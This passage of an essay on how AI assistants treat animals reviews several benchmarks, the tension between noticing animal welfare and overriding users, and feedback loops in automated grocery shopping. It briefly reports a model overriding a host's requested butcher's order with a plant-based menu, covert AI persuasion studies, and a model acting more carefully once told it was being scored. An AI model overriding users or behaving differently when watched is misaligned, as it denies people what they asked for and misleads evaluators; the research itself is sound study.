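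Whether 34% is too low depends on one's ethics. The scoring always treats "morally wrong" as the better answer, but many thoughtful people see nothing wrong with leather boots. The gap between 86% and 34% is more informative because it suggests that the models already know what speciesism is and that teaching them to spot it better would change little. Newer models were not reliably more critical. Claude 3.5, 3.7 and 4 Sonnet called 30%, 19% and 21% of the statements wrong, respectively. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

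Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave models questionnaires that psychologists had used on people. On a seven-point scale of speciesist attitudes, the models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, below the American adult average of about 3.6. But when the models had to choose which of two sinking boats to rescue, they nearly always saved one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than either adults or children had shown. When the choice was between a human and a chimpanzee with equal mental abilities, the models showed no preference, while people still favoured the human. The models' choices may depend more on mental capacity than on species, which would do little to protect animals such as hens. The questionnaires may also have been in the models' training data, and the models may have learned to give socially acceptable answers.

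Their open-ended answers were less even-handed. The researchers asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating various animals. The models went along with the sentence 59% of the time on average for pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins.

### Noticing an animal that nobody has mentioned

SpeciesismBench's prompts specify what the model should look for, unlike a citizen's request to reorder eggs. AnimalHarmBench, released in 2025, came somewhat closer to ordinary use by rating how far a model's answers increased the risk of harm to animals. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* explains that models could score well on the first version by refusing to engage. The scoring also penalised help with illegal acts such as rescuing animals but treated legal practices such as intensive farming as neutral, in effect copying the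 legal exemption for customary farming.

The second version, since renamed ANIMA, has 26 questions in English, some of which don't mention welfare. Another AI model grades each answer on some of 13 criteria, such as whether it considers the animal's interests, offers a cheap way to reduce harm and admits uncertainty. In the first results, on a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1 scored 0.72 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.65.

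These scores are hard to interpret. In March 2026 a reviewer checked the scale by running the benchmark on one model, Qwen3-32B, under different instructions. The model scored about 0.56 when told to be an "orthodox Cartesian dualist", and so to regard animals as machines without minds, and about 0.84 when told to be an antispeciesist. With no instructions it scored 0.79, near the top of that range, even though it recommended pigskin leather. It would therefore have passed if a food authority had required a score of 0.75. The reviewer concluded that a higher score does seem to mean more concern for animals, but that the size of the difference between two scores means little.

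A model can also gain marks by using the right words. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) addresses this by turning ANIMA into a choice between two answers that share most of their vocabulary. Both acknowledge the animal's welfare, but only one concludes in the animal's favour. The other might accept the trade-off or defer to existing practice.

Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, an article by the team that runs a public leaderboard of ANIMA scores, reports that models score nearly perfectly when they see the criteria in advance. They apparently have the knowledge but do not use it unless something prompts them to. The article also reports that scores dropped sharply when an animal's welfare conflicted with a cultural or religious practice, and when the questions were in languages other than English. The reviewer also saw a drop in other languages, but attributed it mainly to Qwen's poor command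 of rare languages such as Tibetan.

### Acting on a user's behalf

An assistant that buys things can do harm without writing anything objectionable. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) tested what ten models would book as travel agents. The test, Travel Agent Compassion (TAC), has 13 scenarios. In each one, a user enthusiastically asks for an experience in some destination without mentioning animals, and the model searches a list of six to eight options and buys tickets. In the Seville scenario, the options are a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and five harmless activities such as a flamenco show.

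The researchers also ran versions with the prices, ratings or list order changed, and repeated everything three times, which gave 156 results per model. A program checked which ticket the model had bought, so nobody had to interpret what it wrote. Picking at random would avoid the harmful options 65% of the time, and no model did better. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest, at 64.7%, and the other nine did significantly worse. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 avoided harm only 19% of the time.

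Brazilek and colleagues then changed only the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before users write to it. The new prompt described an ethical travel company that favours experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" they touch, but it did not name any activity to avoid. The share of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, with a mean gain of 48. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%, but GPT-4.1 only 54%.

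Comparing the models with random choice makes them look worse than they are, because the researchers wrote the scenarios so that the harmful option best matched the request. A user who asks for an authentic Sevillian spectacle has more or less described a bullfight, so a competent agent with no view about animals would score close to zero. Nobody has yet given the same scenarios to human travel agents, who might do no better.

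The 48-point gain is harder to explain away because the users, tools and tickets stayed the same. It shows that the models could find the harmless option and would usually choose it if their employer seemed to care. The researchers acknowledge that the models may only have been following instructions. Even that would give the food authority a reason to inspect the system prompts, which citizens may never see.

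Results also varied widely between activities that harm animals in similar ways. The models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but avoided an Orlando marine park only 1% of the time. They avoided a harmful activity more often when a larger share of the public discussion about it concerned animal welfare. Thirteen scenarios are weak evidence, but the pattern fits the idea that models learn which practices to avoid from what people have already published. If so, they would be least likely to avoid harming animals whose treatment nobody has exposed, and laws against filming on farms would keep evidence of that treatment out of the training data.

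### Paying a price to spare an animal

The TAC scenarios leave it unclear whether a model overlooked the bull or noticed it and disregarded it. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) removed that doubt by telling the model which animal was in the way and how much fuel it would take to spare it. Nine models each drove two simulated tractors across a pasture to bring in corn. Whenever an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually used 2 units of fuel. Each tractor had enough fuel to finish the harvest without hitting anything. Hitting a rock used fuel and damaged the tractor, and every model avoided nearly all the rocks, so misunderstanding the choice probably doesn't explain why a model drove over a pig.

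One version of the instructions said the crew would be scored on harvest, teamwork and morality, but did not define morality. Under these instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4% of the animals it met and GPT-4o mini drove over 98.8%. Terra was also the best harvester, so sparing the animals had not prevented it from harvesting well. When the instructions did not mention morality, Terra drove over every animal, and all eight models with comparable results drove over more than 84%.

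The moral instruction also worked less well when the prompt included instructions about driving. The published prompt had four bullet points of these. They never mentioned animals, though one said that anything in the tractor's path would get flattened for free. Without the bullet points, Claude Sonnet 5 drove over about 3% of the animals instead of 18%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 4% instead of 39%. Removing only the sentence about flattening made a small difference, and a block of irrelevant text of the same length had almost no effect. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that operating instructions make a model reason more like a machine operator and less like a moral agent. A real shopping assistant would have pages of such instructions, about delivery slots, refunds and substitutions.

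All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farmed ones, possibly because farmed animals are worth money to the farmer. Some of the wild species, such as mice, also count as pests. This is roughly the reverse of the result in SpeciesismBench, where models protected dolphins and went along with killing pigs. Among the four models that took both TAC and HarvestBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on TAC and worst on HarvestBench, so we can evidently infer little about one setting from a good result in another. HarvestBench is a game, and some models reasoned that no real animal would die.

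### Holding a position under pushback

*Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested persistence with MANTA, a set of 1,088 five-turn conversations. The user opens with an ordinary question that happens to affect an animal, such as whether a more expensive anti-bark collar is worth the money. The user then asks directly about the animal's welfare, so that the model has to state a position, and argues against that position in the remaining three turns. The user might say that most people don't agonise over this, that it is an old tradition, that higher standards would ruin farmers, that one person's choice makes no difference, or that science hasn't settled whether the animal feels pain.

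Another AI model gave the replies two scores, each from 0 to 1. The first is for bringing up the animal's welfare without being asked, and the second is for keeping to the stated position over the last three turns. The last column gives the share of conversations in which the second score fell by more than 0.1 between the third and fifth turns.

| Model | Raised welfare unasked | Held its position | Conversations in which it gave way |
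|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.579 | 0.760 | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.504 | 0.664 | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.417 | 0.508 | 53.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.476 | 0.422 | 53.2% |
| Mistral Small | 0.365 | 0.390 | 59.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.371 | 0.352 | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.401 | 0.309 | 49.0% |

Models that are better at bringing up animal welfare also tend to be better at standing by what they said, but Gemini ranked fifth on the first and last on the second. Grok gave way in relatively few conversations, partly because its score started low and had less room to fall.

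Models' positions were most stable for companion animals (0.602), followed by wild animals (0.522), farmed animals (0.462) and invertebrates (0.396). Social and economic arguments changed those positions most for every type of animal. These are the arguments a citizen would be most likely to make about eggs, since most people buy them and higher-welfare eggs cost more.

Some of the species ranking may come from the scenarios rather than the animals. When Luong and colleagues changed only the species in a scenario and kept the rest of the wording fixed, the average difference was just 0.027. But they swapped only animals that made sense in the same setting, such as crayfish and shrimp, so they could not compare a dog with a shrimp this way.

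The scoring is the weakest part of MANTA. Three experts rated how well the model had held its position in 40 of the Claude conversations, and they barely agreed. The average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.21, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The automated scores averaged 0.27 higher than the experts', which is more than the gap between first and third place in the table. If the automated scoring inflated every model's score equally, the ranking could still be right. But GPT-5.4 scored Claude while a Claude model scored the other six, so Claude's top score came from a different judge than the rest. A Claude model had also written the opening scenarios.

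It is also debatable whether a model should always hold its position. A user who says that science has not settled whether silkworms feel pain is making a fair point, yet a model loses marks for conceding it. An assistant that never yielded to a good argument would also be a kind of lock-in. Assessors should worry instead about a model whose assessment of the animal changes because the user says other people don't care.

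### Recipes and meal plans

Assistants probably affect the most animals through food, but there is little evidence about what they do in this area. None of these benchmarks measures how often an assistant suggests meat when a user simply asks for a dinner idea. The TAC team lists meal planning as a possible next step.

MANTA comes closest, because many of its opening questions concern cooking or buying food. Models scored lowest for holding their positions in scenarios about food service (0.401) and preparing live food (0.417). Among individual animals, that score was lowest for shrimp (0.374). Models scored only 0.100 for raising the welfare of sardines unasked, so a user who asks about sardines would rarely hear about the fish's welfare.

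A low score of that kind isn't clearly a fault, though. Luong and colleagues say that a model should not lecture someone who wants to know how to season chicken soup, but they would expect it to mention animal welfare when asked about a company's purchasing policy. Most recipe requests are more like the soup question, so a test that only counts mentions of welfare would miss the more important matter of which dishes the assistant suggests.

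An audit of recipes could measure that directly. The authority could send each assistant 1,000 requests for a quick family dinner, with no diet stated, and record the ingredients. It could then compare the results with what people in the country already eat, to see whether the assistant follows existing habits or departs from them. (Whether its suggestions change what people eat is a separate question, which needs a different kind of study.)

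The audit should count the animals killed as well as the meals that contain meat. A chicken provides roughly ten portions and a beef cow more than a thousand. Suppose the country's assistants moved a million dinners a week from beef to chicken, perhaps to help the climate. The share of dinners with meat would stay the same, but each week about 1,000 fewer cows and about 100,000 more chickens would die.

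### The objection to unrequested steering

Many users would not want any of this. Someone who asks for a chicken recipe has chosen a legal food, and may have reasons the assistant doesn't know about, such as an illness, an allergy, a tight budget or a child who is a picky eater. A few companies also supply assistants to very large numbers of people. If those assistants promoted a moral view, the companies would gain an influence over private life that no one had voted to give them. Animal advocates who would welcome such steering might object to an assistant that kept encouraging vegetarians to eat meat.

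*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) uses vegan steering as a test case in research on auditing models for unwanted behaviour. Its method is to train a model briefly on examples of a behaviour and observe how readily the model learns it, because quick learning can indicate a related tendency that ordinary testing missed. In one example, a host catering an anniversary for 50 people asks for a cooking schedule and an order list for the butcher. The model condemns the menu and plans a plant-based one instead.

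The paper does not argue that users dislike such answers and has no data from users. But the other behaviours the researchers trained include crediting a paper to the wrong author and recommending a forbidden answer file, so they evidently did not choose vegan steering as an example of good service. The host in the example asked for a butcher's list and would have good reason to be annoyed by a moral lecture.

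According to the CompassionBench team, people at AI labs also fear that training for compassion would turn their models into "ardent vegans". The team replies that more compassionate models give gentler and more thoughtful answers, not preachy ones. In support, it reports that models rank in much the same order on ANIMA as on a companion test about humans, aliens and digital minds. That suggests compassion may be a general trait, but it doesn't measure how preachy the answers are. The reviewer who tested ANIMA's calibration had the impression that its criteria tend to favour answers that tell people to go vegan. In one question, the owner of a caged pet bird wonders whether the bird is happy. For full marks, the answer has to consider the bird's interests, cite evidence that birds can feel and suggest alternatives, which is a lot to tell someone who is fond of a pet.

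The objection is much weaker when the user has left the choice open. An assistant planning dinner for someone who named no dish has to pick something, and always picking chicken steers the user as much as always picking lentils would. Similarly, in the TAC bookings, a tourist who asked for a traditional experience might be horrified to find herself at a bullfight, and would have wanted to know beforehand.

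### Offering an option without overriding the request

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. When Kane and colleagues score a reply for vegan steering, they distinguish replacing the food the user asked for from offering an optional alternative. Luong and colleagues want models to notice animals, but say they don't want a model that brings up welfare in every query. Both groups would probably accept an assistant that does what the user asked and, when an animal has a good deal at stake, adds one short, accurate suggestion that the user can ignore.

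For the egg order, the assistant could put the usual eggs in the basket and mention that cage-free eggs are available for a little more. If the citizen says no, it buys the usual eggs and doesn't ask again the next week. It could reasonably ask again when something relevant changes, for example if the price difference halves or the authority publishes new footage. If it never asked again, a single "no" on a busy evening might determine which eggs she buys for ten years. When an assistant is about to spend money on something the user has not specified, it should say what it has chosen before it pays.

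This will not satisfy someone who thinks cages are a serious wrong, because how the hen is treated still depends entirely on what the user wants. That complaint is fair, but it is a better argument for a law against cages, which citizens could see and contest, than for assistants that refuse to order the eggs.

### A test for the authority's assistants

The authority could apply these ideas by testing assistants with five kinds of request. It would penalise an assistant for overriding its user as well as for ignoring the animal.

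| Request | What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| An open one, such as planning dinner for four | Ingredients and the number of animals used | The assistant uses more animals than people's existing diets do |
| A specific one, such as a recipe for chicken thighs | Whether the user gets the recipe, and anything added to it | A different dish, or a lecture |
| A purchase that harms an animal in a way the user may not know about | Whether the assistant mentions the harm before paying | The user finds out afterwards |
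| One that affects no animal, such as mending a bicycle | Any mention of animals | The assistant brings them up regardless |
| Pushback after the assistant has made a suggestion | Whether it respects the user's choice, and whether its factual claims change | It says hens don't mind cages because the user seems irritated |

The last row separates respecting a user's refusal from retracting true claims, which MANTA's scoring combines. An assistant can accept the refusal and buy the cheap eggs without retracting anything true it said about hens.

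Testers should use many different requests instead of repeating a few. Each TAC score rests on 156 results but only 13 scenarios. If the results were independent, a model that scored 50% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If the model always did the same thing within a scenario, the 156 results would tell us no more about other bookings than 13 would, and the margin would be about 27 points. With 400 unrelated requests, it would be

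$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{400}} \approx 0.05$$

or 5 points.

Testers should run the assistant as citizens use it, with its complete system prompt, since four lines about driving were enough to change the HarvestBench results. They also need to repeat the tests whenever the underlying model changes. On ANIMA, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score and its successor, Opus 4.6, the highest, which the CompassionBench team attributes to a change in the developer's written principles. None of the benchmark results above covers a model released since September 2026. Old results may not apply even to a model with the same name. The HarvestBench team found that some developers publish only a general name for each model, so a tester cannot tell which exact version answered. A contract with the supplier could require notice of every change.

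The authority should also ask users whether they found a suggestion helpful or intrusive, which none of these benchmarks does. It should keep some of the test requests secret, because a supplier that knew them could train its assistant to pass without changing its everyday behaviour much. When HarvestBench told Claude Sonnet 5 that the test would score its treatment of animals, the share of animals the model drove over fell from 19% to 0.6%.

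## Measure whether assistants reinforce eating habits

Assistants could reinforce eating habits through a loop. An assistant uses data on a citizen's past meals to decide what to suggest and what to buy, and she gets used to eating those meals. The food authority then treats her purchases as evidence of what she wants, and the assistant learns from them again. An audit of recipes can show that an assistant suggests a lot of chicken, but not whether anyone eats more chicken as a result.

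A loop like this might only delay change. Suppose a citizen decides to stop buying eggs from caged hens, but her assistant fills 90% of each week's order by repeating the week before, and she chooses the other 10%. After $n$ weeks, the caged share of her eggs is $0.9^n$, which is about half after seven weeks and 6% after half a year. In practice she would probably tell the assistant to stop. The delay is bad for some hens, but it isn't lock-in, because she wants cage-free eggs the whole time. For copying to lock in the old habit, the repeated orders would also have to change her mind back. The most important thing to find out is therefore whether suggestions change habits.

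### From past meals to new suggestions

A shopping assistant that stores its orders has data on what people eat, but it may still misjudge their preferences. *What Can Large Language Models Do for Sustainable Food?* (Thomas, Yee et al., 2025) tested six language models on 500 pairs of similar recipes. The models had to pick the recipe in each pair that people had rated higher online. The best model was right 64% of the time. When a pair contained a vegetarian dish and a meat dish, the models picked the meat dish more often than people had rated it higher. An assistant with this bias would overestimate how much people prefer meat. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

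A system that learns from its own results can also come to offer less variety. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated recommender systems that retrain on choices they have already influenced. With every system and dataset tested, each person's consumption became less varied over time. If food works the same way, households would eat a narrower range of dinners, though these could as easily be lentils as chicken.

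The authority's counting rule then determines whether purchases count as preferences. Suppose that out of 100 citizens, 25 always insist on caged eggs, 15 always insist on cage-free eggs, and 60 accept whatever the assistant buys. If the default is caged, 85 buy caged eggs. If the default is cage-free, 75 buy cage-free eggs. An authority that counted these purchases as votes would find a large majority for whichever default its designers had picked, even though the citizens' preferences are the same in both cases. It could avoid this by marking automatic purchases and not counting them.

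### Counting a belief twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models mathematically how such a loop could lock in a false belief. Suppose people want to estimate a quantity, such as the share of caged hens with broken bones. Each person forms an estimate from some footage, which gives a noisy but unbiased reading. An AI combines everyone's estimates with its own and reports the result. Each person then updates on the report as if it were independent evidence, although her own estimate went into it. The AI makes the same mistake when it collects the updated estimates, so the same footage is counted repeatedly.

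How much damage this does depends on trust. In the model, a trust level of 1 means treating another's belief as being as reliable as one's own, and 0.1 means giving it a tenth of the weight it claims. Let $N$ be the number of people plus the one AI, $\lambda_1$ the AI's trust in each person and $\lambda_2$ each person's trust in the AI. Each time old evidence travels from the people to the AI and back, its weight changes by a factor of

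$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

With 100 people and one AI, $N = 101$. If both trust levels are 0.09, the factor is $100 \times 0.09 \times 0.09 = 0.81$. Old evidence loses about a fifth of its extra weight on each trip, so new footage eventually dominates and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If both levels are 0.11, the factor is 1.21. After 20 trips, the earliest evidence has about 45 times its original weight, and later footage barely changes the group's estimates. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the true value with probability 1 when the factor is at most 1, and with probability 0 when it is above 1.

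We can't tell from the theorem how wrong the final belief is. The average of a hundred independent, unbiased readings would start out close to the truth, so the group might lock in a fairly small error. That error could go either way, and the group might overestimate the number of broken bones. The greater danger is that the early footage leaves something out. If an exposé later revealed barns that nobody had seen, it would arrive too late to change the group's belief.

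Whether a large country crosses the threshold depends partly on how much weight the AI gives each person's opinion. With ten million citizens and trust levels of 0.001, the factor is 10, which crosses it. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows. If the AI gave each of the ten million citizens a trust of one ten-millionth, the factor would equal $\lambda_2$, and beliefs would lock in only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. An assessor could therefore learn a good deal by measuring how much more confident the system becomes when more people repeat the same view.

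### Simulations and chat records

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models in place of people. They gave 100 copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, starting opinions on four topics from an online debating forum, including population decline and the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising the copies' opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can work when opinions are sentences instead of numbers. But the researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority, and people are more varied than copies of one model.

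The study also used data from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over a year. It extracted the concepts people mentioned, kept those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. Variety fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, though some other measures disagreed about one of the dates. Among the heaviest users, all six versions of the analysis pointed to less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

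Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops happened. Something else may have changed around the same dates. People may also mention fewer moral topics without changing their beliefs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly answered questions, while newer assistants remember their users and buy things for them. The old records might therefore understate the effect of a loop as well as overstate it.

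Later work has not settled the matter. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) reported that, as of June 2026, the full loop, in which people's AI-influenced output becomes training data for the same systems, was still unstudied. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) examined how the variety of research hypotheses and stories changes as more people write them with the same AI. It found that closer interaction between person and AI, together with more varied AI agents, can help preserve variety. This suggests that the narrowing depends partly on design, but the finding may not apply to grocery shopping, which is quite different from writing a story.

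### Why eating is different from estimating

Eating habits depend on taste, price, convenience and values as well as beliefs about farms, and the double-counting model covers only the beliefs. A group can be wrong about the share of hens with broken bones, but there is no true value for how much someone should like eggs. A person who buys the cheapest eggs because money is tight has not made an error that better evidence would correct.

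Beliefs about taste and price are partly protected from the loop, because every meal and bill gives people new evidence. But an assistant that never orders lentils could keep someone from finding out that she likes them. Beliefs about hens are much less protected, because most people never see a hen barn. If they ask their assistant what one is like, the answer may be the only evidence they get.

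A model from Google DeepMind deals with values directly. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, assume that an assistant's picture of its user is a running average of the values she has held, and that talking to it pulls her towards that picture. Meanwhile, she adapts to a society that keeps changing. If $a$ is the strength of the assistant's pull, $u$ is how quickly it updates its picture and $w$ is how quickly she adapts, then she trails behind society by

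$$\frac{a+u}{u\,w}$$

steps of the simulation. With their usual settings, $a = u = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant had no pull. If the assistant updated five times as fast, the lag would fall to 24.

Tomašev and colleagues present this as a risk of lock-in, but under steady change the user still moves as fast as society does, with a longer lag. After a sudden change, simulated users whose assistant pulled on them strongly stayed badly adapted for the rest of a short simulation. In the equations for a single user, though, she eventually catches up if society stops changing. Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "trust trap", in which a user keeps relying on an assistant because it agrees with her, even when both are out of date. All of this comes from equations and simulations, with no data from people, and assumes that something pulls the user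 towards new values. If nothing in a citizen's life prompts her to think about hens, her views may stay the same with or without an assistant.

### Defaults and menus

Experiments on how food is offered are most relevant to automatic shopping, because they change what people get without first changing their minds. Pelle Guldborg Hansen and colleagues varied the registration forms for three Danish conferences, making either meat or vegetarian lunch the default and the other available on request. Between 2% and 13% of people had the vegetarian lunch when meat was the default, compared with 86% to 89% when the vegetarian lunch was. Few people care enough about one conference lunch to change a form, but they might care more about every dinner at home.

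Changing the range of options has a smaller effect. Emma Garnett and colleagues studied more than 94,000 meals at university cafeterias in England in 2017. In an experiment at one cafeteria, raising the share of options that were vegetarian from a quarter to a half increased vegetarian meals' share of sales by about 8 percentage points. They found no sign that diners compensated by buying more meat at other mealtimes, but they had data only on meals bought in the cafeterias.

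The main gap in this research is whether the effects last. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, a meta-analysis of 112 interventions, notes that vegetarian defaults at university events sometimes have large effects, but raises the question of what people eat at the next meal or the next day. More rigorous studies in the meta-analysis also tended to report smaller effects. A default that works once may not change a habit, but an assistant can set a default for every order, so the effect might last as long as the default does, even if nobody's tastes change.

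Some trials have followed people after the help stopped. *Replacing meat with alternative plant-based products (RE-MAP)* randomly assigned 115 regular meat-eaters to receive either four weeks of free meat substitutes, recipes and information, or nothing. The people who got the substitutes had been eating about 130 grams of meat a day. At four weeks, the programme had cut their consumption by 63 grams a day relative to the other group. At eight weeks, a month after the free food ended, the difference was still 39 grams, with a plausible range of 16 to 62. Much of the reduction therefore lasted for at least a month, though only volunteers were studied. An assistant that only reordered a shopping list would probably have less effect, since RE-MAP gave people free food.

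*Restructuring physical micro-environments to reduce the demand for meat*, a systematic review, found similar hints in two studies that supplied people with plant-based alternatives. Demand for meat was still below its starting level several months after the supply ended. Neither study had a control group, and both combined the food with teaching or encouragement, so we can't tell how much the food contributed.

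AI can already design menus that shift people's hypothetical food choices. Thomas and colleagues asked a language model to write plant-based dishes and predict how much people would like them, then used an optimisation program to choose 36 dishes from the new and original ones. In online experiments with 552 participants in total, the best AI-designed menu cut the greenhouse gas emissions of people's choices by 79% without making them less satisfied with their options. Nobody received or paid for a meal. The menu did not measurably reduce the estimated use of animals, which rose by 3.5%, a difference small enough to be chance.

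### What conversations change

Assistants might also influence eating habits through conversation. The best test so far of slow, covert influence is about economics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

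This result suggests that assistants are unlikely to quietly talk people into indifference to animals, or out of it. It may not apply fully to food, because people ask about dinner more often than about economic policy, which would give an assistant more chances to influence them. An assistant that chooses someone's groceries could also affect what they eat without persuading them of anything.

Open persuasion works much better, but its effect fades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found, across nearly 19,000 conversations, that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, professional fundraisers and ordinary people. Among participants surveyed again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give about 15 pence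 more of a £1 bonus to charity than the fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of AI's persuasive effect remained after a month.

A weekly reminder might keep the effect going, if people tolerate it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla point out that a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not appeared outside them, which is consistent with people avoiding such conversations.

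The few studies of AI conversations about meat measure people's attitudes rather than what they eat. In *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption* (Karakaş and Jaeger, 2025), 101 people talked briefly to ChatGPT about meat. Afterwards, they were less committed to eating meat and less convinced that it is natural and necessary, but no less convinced that it is normal and nice. Those last two beliefs may well matter more when people choose what to eat. The study had no comparison group, so some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Chatbots that argued for eating less meat go back at least to *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot* (2019), which recruited 50 people for each version and asked whether they would consider cutting down. *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (2025) used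 simulated people and left human tests for later. An authority that wants to know whether these conversations change what people eat will have to run its own trial.

### When assistants would strengthen or weaken a habit

The same methods can persuade people in either direction. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, told language models to argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but telling them to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion depended on how many factual claims a speaker made, and that inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Unless someone requires it to be accurate, an egg producer's assistant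 could therefore be as convincing when it says hens are happy as a campaigner's assistant is when it describes their cages.

An assistant is most likely to strengthen a meat habit when it repeats old orders without asking, counts automatic purchases as the user's choices and is slow to update its picture of the user. The effect would probably be greatest for people who don't care much either way, as in the studies that Kanwal and Tran reviewed. It would be worse if the assistant also understated what animals feel. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) reports that three small language models with ordinary safety training rated animals' minds at 4.0 out of 10 on average, while people rated them at 6.3.

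An assistant could weaken the habit if it regularly suggested something new, responded quickly when the user changed her mind and answered questions about farms accurately. Many people mainly want a quick, cheap dinner that the children will eat, and they may not mind much which dish it is. Moral appeals are riskier. *When Moral Appeals Backfire and Discourage the Adoption of Plant-Based Meat Alternatives* (2026) found that an appeal about animal welfare made people more willing to buy plant-based meat only if they were not very attached to meat, and discouraged others. An assistant with enough information about its user could avoid the appeal where it would backfire, but it would then say the least about animals to the people who eat the most meat.

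In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes every day for 28 days. They report that AI support changed whom people preferred to confide in, even when they had not chosen that support. The result is only a hint about food preferences, but it suggests that four weeks of use can be enough to change what people want.

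### A randomised trial of defaults

The food authority could test whether assistants reinforce eating habits before it relies on the assistants' data. It should start before most people have an assistant, because *The social consequences of AI delegation* warns that there may soon be no group left whose behaviour AI has not influenced.

*Self‐control strategies to reduce meat consumption* (Seffen, König and Dohle, 2026) offers a small template. The study measured in grams the meat that 156 German students ate, with a baseline week, three weeks of intervention and a follow-up in week 9. But the students already wanted to eat less meat, and a loop may take longer than three weeks to appear. The authority could use a four-week baseline, 26 weeks with different assistants, then 12 weeks in which everyone gets the same neutral shopping list, with the items in random order and none preselected.

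The trial would randomly assign households rather than individuals to five groups, because people who live together share meals. In two groups, the assistant would select the household's usual products by default, and in two others it would select plant-based or higher-welfare products. In each pair, one group's assistant would keep learning from the orders it places, while the other's would keep using the profile from the baseline weeks. The fifth group would have the neutral list throughout. Every household could change any item in one step.

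Comparing a learning assistant with a fixed one tests for the loop. Without that comparison, the trial would show only that defaults affect purchases, which we already have good reason to believe.

Suppose daily meat consumption differs between people with a standard deviation of 70 grams, and the authority wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-gram difference between two groups. It would need about

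$$\frac{16 \times 70^2}{5^2} \approx 3{,}100$$

households in each group. Testing whether learning widens the gap between the two defaults involves four groups at once, which doubles the number to about 6,300 each, or roughly 31,000 households in all. That is a large trial, but a country of ten million people could manage it.

| What to record | How to record it | Sign of a reinforcing loop |
|---|---|---|
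| Animal products bought, in grams and in animals killed | All orders, with automatic purchases marked | The gap between the defaults keeps growing with learning assistants but stays level with fixed ones |
| Food eaten elsewhere | A week of food diaries in each phase | The same gap appears in restaurants and canteens |
| Choices without a default | Orders from the neutral list in the last 12 weeks | The gap remains after the defaults end |
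| Tastes, beliefs about farms and values, separately | Ratings of dishes, factual questions and questions about policy | Answers drift towards whatever the household has been receiving |
| Response to new evidence | Orders after a random half of each group sees farm footage in week 13 | Households with learning assistants change more slowly |
| The assistant's picture of the user | The stored profile, compared with what she says she wants | The profile becomes more certain while her own answers do not |

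The diaries matter because someone who gets lentils at home may order a burger at lunch. *Two Birds, One Stone* used a Facebook Messenger chatbot to collect diaries every day for two weeks, so the method need not be expensive. But keeping a diary can change how people eat, which is a reason to have every group keep diaries, and for only a week at a time.

If the gap between the defaults appeared in the first week, stayed level and disappeared with the neutral list, the assistants would be influencing choices the way a cafeteria menu does. The authority would still need to leave automatic purchases out of its count, but it would have little reason to fear that assistants were changing what people want. If the gap grew and then persisted with the neutral list, the authority should worry, even if people were shifting towards lentils, because its measure of citizens' preferences would partly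 reflect the influence of its own software.

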